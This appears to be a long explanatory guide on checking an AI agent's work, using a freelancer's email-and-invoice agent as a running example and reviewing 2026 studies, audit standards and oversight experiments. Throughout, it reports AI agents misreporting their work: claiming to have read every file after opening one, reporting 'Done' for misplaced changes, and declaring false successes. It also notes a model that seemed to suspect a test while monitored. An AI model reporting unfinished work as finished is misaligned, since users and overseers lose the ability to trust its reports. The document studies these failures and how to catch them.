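Whether the improvement in reliability counts as small depends partly on the scale. The overall score can't go above 1, and many agents' robustness was already close to that. The shortfall from a perfect score is 0.31 for the least reliable agents and 0.13 for the most reliable, a reduction of more than half. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy, and that agents would reach full reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

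The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models and slightly more reliable on the airline tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability also varies considerably by task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. The final version also corrected the formula for consistent outcomes, which had given zero to any task where the five runs didn't all agree, so the consistency figures in the February version are too low.

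The tracker had no newer models in late November 2026, so it can't show how reliable the latest ones are. It covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and neither benchmark resembles a freelancer's mail. The tracker recommends that agent users build tests from their own data.

A newer model may also do worse on a particular job. In Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, GPT-5.6 scored below GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with the same visible settings, although Toloka tested the two at different times and couldn't rule out hidden changes in the service. If the freelancer's agent switches to a new model, its old results no longer count towards the 3/*n* bound, and it should pass the test set again before it goes back to the real inbox.

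## Why an agent's report does not show that the work was done

When the agent goes back to the real inbox, the freelancer gets a daily report but has no answer sheet to check the work against. In 2026, several research teams compared agents' reports with their traces or with the end state, and found that agents often report unfinished work as finished.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which twelve models were asked to review collections of files and the researchers then checked which files each agent had read. One of the five tasks was to plan a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents, and another was to check 240 mathematical proofs. The other three used collections of 100 to 221 program code files. Each of the eight commercial models could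 take in any of these collections whole. The instructions asked the agent to state what its review had covered and did not pressure it to exaggerate.

Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as read if a tool result contained at least one line of text that appeared in no other file. A file name alone didn't count, but a single line in a search result did, so the measure favours the agent. A second model then compared the report with the list of unread files. The researchers repeated this judgement eight times for each incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

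| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read part of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Agent skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed to have read them all | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap in its report. The share of incomplete runs with such a report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

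In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports misled without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one hadn't opened 85 of the files. The freelancer's agent might similarly report that it "processed all 50 messages" after seeing only the subject lines of some.

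The reports that mentioned no gap were the 622 misleading ones and, presumably, the 366 from complete reviews. So 63% of the reviews that looked complete had skipped at least one file, compared with 68% of all reviews. A user could therefore learn almost nothing from such a report about whether the agent had opened every file.

Each task contained between one and four planted defects, such as a disabled response to a fraud alarm, or a nightly backup that reported success while failing. The researchers had first confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files. During the reviews, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had read part of every file. Agents that disclosed a gap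 missed even more, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

A review could cover every file and still be shallow. In 17.8% of the runs with full file coverage, the agent read less than half of the unique lines.

Some agents split the work among subagents, which are helper agents that each do part of a task and return a summary. To find out whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half:

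| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because agents finished more of the work. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was even less likely to disclose it. Using subagents therefore improves the average review but gives the user no more reason to believe a claim that the review is complete.

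### Reports on real projects

OverclaimBench used tasks that researchers had designed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between software developers and agents on real projects. They took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions and compared its claims with the trace up to that point. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the trace or went beyond what it supported, and 100 of these reports contained two or more such claims.

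These "unfaithful" claims include overclaims, wrong descriptions of work the agent did, and guesses, stated as fact, about the cause of a fault.

To classify the errors, the researchers used a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded or corrected. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Example |
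|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending finished changes to the wrong copy of a project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check applied to the old one |

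In many of these cases the agent had done real work. In the first example, it had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it reported "Done", but the changes weren't where the user needed them. The freelancer's agent could make the same kind of mistake by writing a good reply and saving it under the wrong client's message. A trace that shows real work therefore doesn't prove that the claim at the end of the report is true.

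After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). These figures include any repairs to the work itself, so they overstate the effort caused by the wrong claim alone. They also leave out the user's own time between messages, which may add up to more than the recorded agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions.

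The sessions came from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the 37.24% may not apply to other work. The classification also covers only errors that users noticed, and they probably notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation. The researchers then built an automatic detector, which has a model compare each claim with the trace.

### When the trace looks right too

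Even a report that matches the trace can be wrong about the end state.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested agents on seven websites they hosted themselves. One task was to mark all five unread invoice emails as read without changing any other message. Agents attempted each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers had introduced a problem, such as a slow connection or a decoy item. The researchers scored each attempt by checking the data stored by the site and ignored what the agent reported.

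One of these problems was a forged confirmation, in which the site sent its usual success reply but changed nothing. Six agents that read web pages as text met this kind of problem in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, received the forged reply and ended the task without opening the order to check its status. The same agent had completed the return on the normal site.

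That agent didn't overclaim, because its report matched a success message in its trace. Only the order page would have shown the owner that no return existed.

Across all the problems, 54% to 85% of the runs that agents marked as finished had failed, depending on the model. The rate should be much lower in ordinary browsing, because the researchers broke the sites on purpose. But they designed every problem so that a competent person could notice it and work around it, and people mostly did. People's first-attempt success rate fell by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, while the six agents' success rate fell by an average of 22.9 points across the full set.

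*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the end state contradicts the claim. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained none. Advani examined 9,876 test conversations in which agents from eight model families handled customer-service requests. False success made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks.

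In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks could independently check whether the change had worked, which may have discouraged or corrected false claims. That would be encouraging for owners who check the results themselves, but Advani tested only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

Advani also analysed older agents on tasks involving email, calendars, payments and shopping. These agents could record each task as a success or a failure, and they recorded a success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status. That figure excludes agent designs that always recorded success, because their status carried no information.

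### Why agents report unfinished work as finished

One proposed cause of false reports is training. A model learns partly from graders, human or automated, that score its attempts. If a grader reads a convincing summary but doesn't check the work behind it, training rewards the summary. An honest report of partial work may then score lower than a false report of complete work. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported. In that case, it didn't have to learn the difference between finishing a task and reporting it finished until it met longer or more tedious work.

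Smyth and colleagues didn't test either version of this explanation. The most direct evidence they cite comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. OpenAI's training may have been too narrow, as Smyth and colleagues believe, or faulty grading may be only part of the cause.

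Agents may also misjudge the state of the work. In the proof task, some agents approved the flawed proof even though they had it in front of them, and restated the faulty step in its correct form. They appear to have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. Advani found something similar in the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest share of false successes in the customer-service tests. Its reasoning included an explanation of why the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

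*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which covers ten models controlling embodied agents that move around and handle objects, complicates this explanation. Between 65% and 88% of their false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. These agents weren't just mistaking nearly finished work for finished work, although a model could still have misread what it saw from the start. Misjudgement is a less convincing explanation for an agent's claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one, because that agent had access to a record of what it had opened.

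The third cause is trust in a tool's reply, and the browser study provides the best evidence for it. Yin and colleagues changed only the website, keeping the task and model the same, so they could attribute the difference in results to that change. Misplaced trust might also explain why using subagents made the main agent less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. The main agent receives a summary from each subagent, much as it receives a reply from a website, and may pass on a false one. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can do this, but their experiment didn't isolate the effect of misplaced trust.

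The causes need different remedies. If a reply was misleading, the freelancer can tell the agent to reopen the spreadsheet and read the new rows before reporting. That might also correct some misjudgements. It won't help with an agent that reports steps it never took, because such an agent can also report a check it never made. The freelancer would have to confirm in the trace that the check happened or open the spreadsheet themselves.

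### Easier tasks and newer models

The freelancer's agent handles about 50 messages a day, far less material than most OverclaimBench tasks contained. Smyth and colleagues made their collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

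Agents don't necessarily report failures more accurately on easier tasks, though they should fail less often on them. When agents failed in Advani's tests on personal apps, they recorded success 88.2% of the time on the easiest tasks and 70.1% of the time on the hardest.

An owner needs to know how likely it is that a task failed when the agent reported success, and this depends heavily on how often the agent fails. In the customer-service tests, agents completed more than 80% of tasks. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of such claims were clearly false. Suppose the freelancer's agent makes a mistake on 2% of days. If it reports success every day, its reports are right 98% of the time, but the freelancer learns nothing from them. If it discloses half of its mistakes, the chance of a mistake on a day when it reports success is about 1% instead of 2%.

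A failure that occurs repeatedly on one task may not occur on another. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a tester who claimed that silent failures were a general property of browser agents. The tester built two new tasks to reproduce the failures, saw none in ten runs and retracted the claim. Ten clean runs don't show that the agents were reliable, because they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the freelancer's invoices. But the result is a good reason not to apply a failure rate from one test to every agent and task.

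Model developers now test for false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OverclaimBench. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to prevent it. The ratios therefore aren't estimates of how often either model misreports its work in daily use, though they do suggest real progress.

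OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating success, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Astra's lower rate is harder to interpret because its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The results are also relevant to persistent agents because OpenAI's dots run on Astra.

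A good score on a company's own test may not carry over to other work. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 skipped a file in 53 of 100 runs and gave a misleading report in 40 of those 53. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right.

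Newer models aren't more honest in every respect. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew were false. This is a different fault from claiming that unfinished work is done. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 on automated tests of general behaviour, but slightly worse than Opus 5.

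The freelancer can measure how honestly their agent reports its work by including its reports in the test set. For each test run, they would note whether the report matched the rows, drafts and archived messages the agent actually produced. The most informative cases are those the agent can't finish, such as the mailbox with an expired login.

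## Checking the result against the sources and accounts it should match

Even without an answer sheet, the freelancer has the mail the agent worked from, and the bank and suppliers have records the agent never touched. Comparing the result with these can reveal errors the agent's report leaves out, provided the comparison starts in the right place.

### The 474 deleted files

Rajiv (2026), in *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, describes sending an agent to tidy a folder of personal notes on 17 July. The agent collected the bookmarks from the notes in a table, with one link per row, and deleted 474 files. It reported thoroughly on what the files had contained and which handful it had kept on purpose.

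Rajiv found the report convincing but still counted the deletions in the folder's version history, opened four of the kept files, and compared about eight rows of the table with the notes they came from. The count matched, the four files were there, and the rows were right.

Later that night, a separately written program went through the original notes and found links that weren't in the table. The first conversion had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. Adding the 196 missing links, 21% of the total, took the table from 723 rows to 919. Rajiv could recover them because the version history still held the deleted files.

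A missing link has no row, so reading the existing rows more carefully or sampling more of them wouldn't have revealed it. The recovery added rows without removing any, and someone could have confirmed all 723 original rows without finding a fault.

Rajiv did look at the notes behind the eight rows, but each had only one link. A note with two links might have revealed the problem. If each row came from a different note, eight random rows would have had about a 65% chance of leading to at least one note with extra links. Even then, someone checking whether a row is right would see that its link matched the note and move on. It is better to check whether every link in each note has a row. Checking 23 random notes this way would have given a 95% chance of finding the fault.

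### Correctness and completeness

A result is correct if every item in it is right, and complete if it contains every item it should. To check correctness, the owner traces each item in the result back to the source. To check completeness, the owner starts from the source and finds out where each item went.

Auditors make the same distinction. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public companies' auditors, warns that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor looking for purchases missing from a company's books might start from the payments the company made afterwards.

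Checking more of a result doesn't reveal what was left out of it, and even some professional auditors miss this. Mauldin and Wolfe (2013), in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, gave 81 senior auditors from the largest accounting firms a case in which a fault left items out of a company's estimate. The auditors knew about the fault, but 33% judged that testing a larger sample of the same estimate would deal with it. Those tests would have found no error, because neither the estimate nor the tests included the missing items. An owner who suspects an omission and checks 16 rows instead of eight makes the same mistake.

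AI models find omissions harder to spot too. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. The models detected wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry directly, but has to work out what the list should have contained to notice a missing one.

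### Five notes with known answers

Rajiv turned the case into a small exercise that deletes nothing. It uses five fictional notes:

- Note a has one link.
- Note b has two links.
- Note c has the same link as note a.
- Note d has no link, only a reminder to bring a printed route map to a workshop.
- Note e has a link and a tip about which entrance to use when it rains.

Each row of the table records a link and the note it came from. A correct conversion therefore has five rows with four different links, and it keeps the full text of notes d and e. Here is how some faulty conversions compare:

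| Result | Rows | Different links | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Drops the second link in b | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Drops c's row as a duplicate | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives e the wrong link | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Cuts the entrance tip from e | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Counting can't catch the wrong link or the missing tip, because all three totals are right. The exercise's checking program catches both by comparing every pairing of note and link, and the full text of the kept notes, with answers Rajiv wrote beforehand. In Rajiv's runs, it rejected all six wrong results. It also caught four deliberately faulty converters, one of which, like the original, took only the first link from each note.

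The owner has to decide first which text is worth keeping, because the program can't. Rajiv recommends also writing down deliberate omissions so that someone can review them. For example, the freelancer's list might include a payment reminder marked "no row, already entered", since the reminder would otherwise look like a missed invoice.

### The methods and their blind spots

For a table like the freelancer's, the methods get stronger and usually slower in this order: opening the spreadsheet, comparing totals, matching items, and working out the result again independently. Tracing claims and asking a recipient are useful when there aren't two lists to compare.

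The quickest check is to open the spreadsheet and mailbox directly. This exposes work that never happened. *Agents of Chaos* describes cases where agents reported finishing a task but the system's state showed otherwise. The check works especially well when the agent should have added nothing, as in the sent folder, which should contain only the freelancer's own messages. But the spreadsheet won't show an invoice that has no row, and the sent folder won't show a message that the agent sent from another account or deleted afterwards.

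Comparing counts and totals takes a little longer. If there are 60 invoices in the mail and 57 rows, at least three invoices are missing. Even if there are 60 rows, one could be a duplicate that hides a missing invoice. Comparing the total amounts will usually expose this, because the duplicated and missing invoices are unlikely to be for the same sum. The size of a difference can also suggest its cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine. For example, if the agent enters 1,540 as 1,450, the totals differ by 90.

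A count can also be wrong because the list is cut short. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, points out that many tools return a first page of results without showing what they left out. For example, a search finds 343 accounts but returns only 100. If 12 of those 100 meet a condition, the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because the other 243 are unchecked. If a mail search stops at 50 messages, an agent could count the invoices in them correctly and still miss others. The freelancer should take the count from the mail program, after making sure it shows every result.

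Matching means pairing each emailed invoice with its row by supplier name and invoice number. An invoice without a row was missed, and a row without an invoice may be duplicated or made up. Once both lists exist, a spreadsheet formula can do most of the pairing. Matching finds errors that leave the totals unchanged, but only if the list of invoices is complete. An invoice that went to spam or came by post may be missing from both lists.

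The agent shouldn't list the invoices by reading through the inbox, because it might overlook the same ones again. A mail search is safer. Chen and colleagues gave models short word lists and asked for every word that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models scored only 0.26 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 means no omissions and no wrong inclusions. When the same models wrote the rule as a small program, they scored about 0.99. These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning almost eliminated a similar weakness in GPT-5.1. Still, it makes sense to have a model write a search that covers known suppliers and common invoice terms, then let the mail program find the messages.

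Independent recomputation means producing the result a second time by a different method, which is how Rajiv's missing links were found. Running the same agent again isn't independent, and another model may misread the same confusing layout. Zhang adds that repeating the work is sometimes impossible because the original data has changed. If the freelancer enters all 60 invoices by hand, the check takes as much effort as the original work.

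An easier alternative is to check the result against records kept by someone else. PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from within the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through others. By the same reasoning, the freelancer should download the bank statement personally instead of having the agent fetch and summarise it.

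For written work, the owner can open the cited page or message and confirm that it supports the claim. This catches invented claims and misreadings, but, as with Rajiv's eight rows, it doesn't show whether something important has been left out.

### Asking the person at the other end

A client can confirm that a reply arrived, and a supplier which invoices it sent, but people often miss errors in what they are asked to confirm. Auditors write to a company's customers to confirm what those customers owe, and researchers have tested this method by putting mistakes in the letters. *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (Yeary, 1975) reviews several of these experiments.

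Davis, Neter and Palmer altered a code number on statements sent to customers of a Minnesota bank. 59% of customers reported the error when the letter asked for a reply either way, compared with 44% when it asked for a reply only if something was wrong. Warren sent wrong balances to members of a credit union, and the figures were 29% and 17%. Both studies used paper letters half a century ago, so the percentages may not apply to email, but silence is weak evidence that everything is right.

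An open question makes the recipient look up the answer. The freelancer could ask a supplier "Which October invoices did you send me?" instead of "You sent me three invoices in October, is that right?" But fewer people may reply. In an experiment by Sauls, 54% of bank customers ignored a form that asked them to fill in their balance, compared with 28% for a form that already stated it.

To confirm amounts, it may be better to list the individual invoices in the request, as the Journal of Accountancy suggests that customers may then spot discrepancies more readily. Warren found that people were more likely to report errors that were unfavourable to them, so a supplier will probably mention an invoice the freelancer never paid but may not mention one the freelancer paid twice.

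### The freelancer's month

At the end of October, the freelancer matches 60 invoices in the mail to 60 rows and finds no errors. The next step is to reconcile the spreadsheet with the bank, which means explaining every difference between the two totals. They will differ even if the agent made no mistakes, because some of October's invoices are still unpaid and some of September's were paid in October:

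| | Amount |
|---|---|
| October's 60 invoices | $18,400 |
| Less October invoices not yet paid | −$3,100 |
| Plus September invoices paid in October | +$2,450 |
| Expected payments to suppliers | $17,750 |
| Actual payments to suppliers | $18,170 |
| Unexplained difference | $420 |

The freelancer checks the bank statement and finds that a $420 payment to a software company has no row in the spreadsheet. The company charges the freelancer's account automatically and posts its invoices only on its website, so the agent had no email to process, and comparing the mail with the spreadsheet could not have revealed the omission.

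Bank records may not reveal the agent's errors if the freelancer uses the spreadsheet to decide what to pay. An invoice that the agent missed will be absent from both records, and the totals will agree. They will also agree if the agent enters $1,450 instead of $1,540 and the freelancer pays $1,450. The original invoice or a statement from the supplier would show the error. Bank reconciliation therefore works best for automatic charges and other payments that don't depend on the spreadsheet.

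Archived messages are harder to check because there is no list of the questions that needed an answer. Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a company's files for evidence and set aside everything that seems irrelevant. They can test the search by reading a random sample of the documents they set aside, a check called an elusion test. In a US dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, an order required Deal Genius to run this test, according to a later ruling reproduced by FindLaw.

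A few misses in a sample can mean many in the full set. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 documents from the discard pile contains three relevant ones, so the whole pile could contain anywhere from 60 to 810. If the freelancer reads a random 100 of the 840 messages archived in a month and finds no unanswered questions, the archive could still contain as many as 23. Reading those 100 messages takes about 25 minutes.

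The first ten minutes are better spent on a targeted search. The freelancer can list archived messages from current clients and look for any without a later reply, which covers the most expensive mistakes. Checking a sample of the remaining messages can then catch other mistakes, such as a missed enquiry from a possible new client.

The sample alone can't show what share of all the questions the agent handled properly. To work out that share, the freelancer would also have to check the messages the agent left in the inbox, since some of them may not have needed a reply. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overstate how much a search found.

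### Eight finished jobs and an outdated record

On the night of the bookmark cleanup, Rajiv also had eight agents working in parallel, each converting a different project to the same file format. Each agent finished and reported success, but the shared document tracking the whole effort was out of date. The agents had been careful to leave each other's work alone, so none of them had updated it with all eight results. Rajiv noticed this by reading the eight reports together. He also found that the notes for a separate, paused project no longer matched the work left to do.

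Checking each agent's output against its own assignment would have found nothing wrong, because updating the shared document wasn't part of any assignment. The list for a completeness check therefore has to come from the whole job. Suppose the freelancer has one agent booking travel and another entering receipts. Both can do their work correctly while the client's project budget still shows last month's costs. The budget belongs on the list, with a specific person or agent assigned to update it after the others finish.

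### Summaries and research briefs

Two good summaries of the same email thread can differ in almost every sentence, so the owner has no single right answer to check a summary against. Auditors have a similar problem when a company relies on an outside expert, for instance to value a building. Under *AS 1105*, they evaluate the expert's data, significant assumptions and methods, and consider whether the findings support the company's figures. An owner can examine an agent's research similarly, by checking whether it meets the requirements, what the agent assumed and what it left out.

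Suppose the freelancer asks the agent for accounting software that costs under $30 a month, connects to their bank and exports files their accountant can use. The freelancer can check the recommended product against each requirement on the maker's own website. They should take the requirements from their original request, because the agent's restatement may have dropped one.

Checking the agent's assumptions takes more thought. "Under $30 a month" might mean the price with monthly billing or the lower price for paying a year in advance. Zhang argues that no mechanism inside a data system can establish whether an agent understood what its user meant, so the owner has to check this. It helps to ask the agent to list its assumptions, then see whether changing any of them would change the recommendation. The list may still omit an assumption that the agent treated as fact.

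Omissions are probably the most common fault in at least one kind of summary, the clinical notes that AI tools write from recordings of medical consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of these notes, cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

The researchers checked a set of notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing, adding or changing a fact. AI judges scored both versions. When a fact had been added or changed, the judges scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Asking the judges to look for missing information, or having them vote, made little difference.

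It helped to list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 6% of intact notes and 37% of notes with an omission, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions. An owner can do the same without a model. Before reading the summary of a client's email thread, the freelancer can search the thread for amounts, dates and questions, write them down and tick off the ones that appear in the summary. This tests only the facts on the list, but those are often the ones that would cost money if missed.

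Some omissions are hard to notice because a trace of the fact remains. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the best of these judges did little better than chance when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. A summary of the freelancer's thread might end with "the client accepted the revised fee" without ever giving the amount, and someone reading quickly might think it covers the fee.

It's also risky to check the result against an existing summary. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The freelancer should draw up the list directly from the emails.

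Tables in a research brief need both kinds of check. In an example from *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the results of a cancer trial in a single pass. The table should have had 12 rows, but the model left out two and made at least one error in each of eight others. A system that had the same model reread the paper and correct its first attempt got the whole table right. The researchers chose this one table to illustrate the problem, but it shows why the freelancer should count the rows in the original as well as check the numbers.

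A research brief can also miss sources the agent never found, and listing facts from the cited pages won't reveal them. "No complaints about this product" may mean there are none, or that the agent searched only the maker's website. The freelancer can ask which sites and search terms the agent used, then spend five minutes on a search it didn't try. If that search turns up a serious complaint, the agent should search again before the freelancer buys anything.

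## How well people catch an agent's errors when they review its work

Most of the checks described so far rely on a person noticing errors in a result. In experiments, people often miss errors, even when their only job is to look for them and they have a record of the agent's steps.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

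In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting recipes went wrong in five of ten. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save over four visits to an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of its twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

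The most common fault in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price in six attempts and guessed it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. These counts combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them, so they don't measure how well people review.

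The second study isolated the reviewing. Participants looked at tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether its answer was correct, using one of three summaries:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
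| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The list marked each requirement as met or unmet and named the choices the agent made on its own, such as assuming that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants did best with the list, but they still misjudged about a third of the wrong answers. Each percentage for wrong answers appears to be based on only 23 judgements. The three summaries also came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the gap.

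For the third study, the researchers added the list to the agent's full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each used this display for half of their tasks and the ordinary one for the other half. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, though a difference that size could be chance in such a small group. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one.

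The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that that small gain came from accepting two more right answers with the new one. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers had prepared the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

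The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so the errors participants saw may not be typical of current agents. A better agent makes fewer errors, but nothing in these studies suggests that its owner will be better at catching the ones that remain.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

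In the aquarium task, a sensible plan is to open the aquarium's website, find the ticket prices, add up four visits and subtract the price of the passes. That plan looks just as good if the agent guessed one of the prices. A reviewer sees that it matches what they would have done and accepts the answer, because a summary of the steps doesn't show that the agent carried one out wrongly. This may be why reviewers did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the process.

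Some participants also accepted an answer because it came with screenshots, without opening all of them. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

Looking at the process did help some participants. The agent was supposed to find reviews by parents, and one participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. Others felt lost when they had only the list of requirements, and went back to the full trace more often. A list of steps can therefore reveal a step the agent left out, but it is much less useful for finding one the agent did badly. For example, "Opened each invoice and entered the total" would be just as accurate a description if the freelancer's agent had typed 1,450 instead of 1,540.

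### When the agent is usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the concern about agents to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that describes complacency as paying less attention to whatever the machine is handling.

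In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

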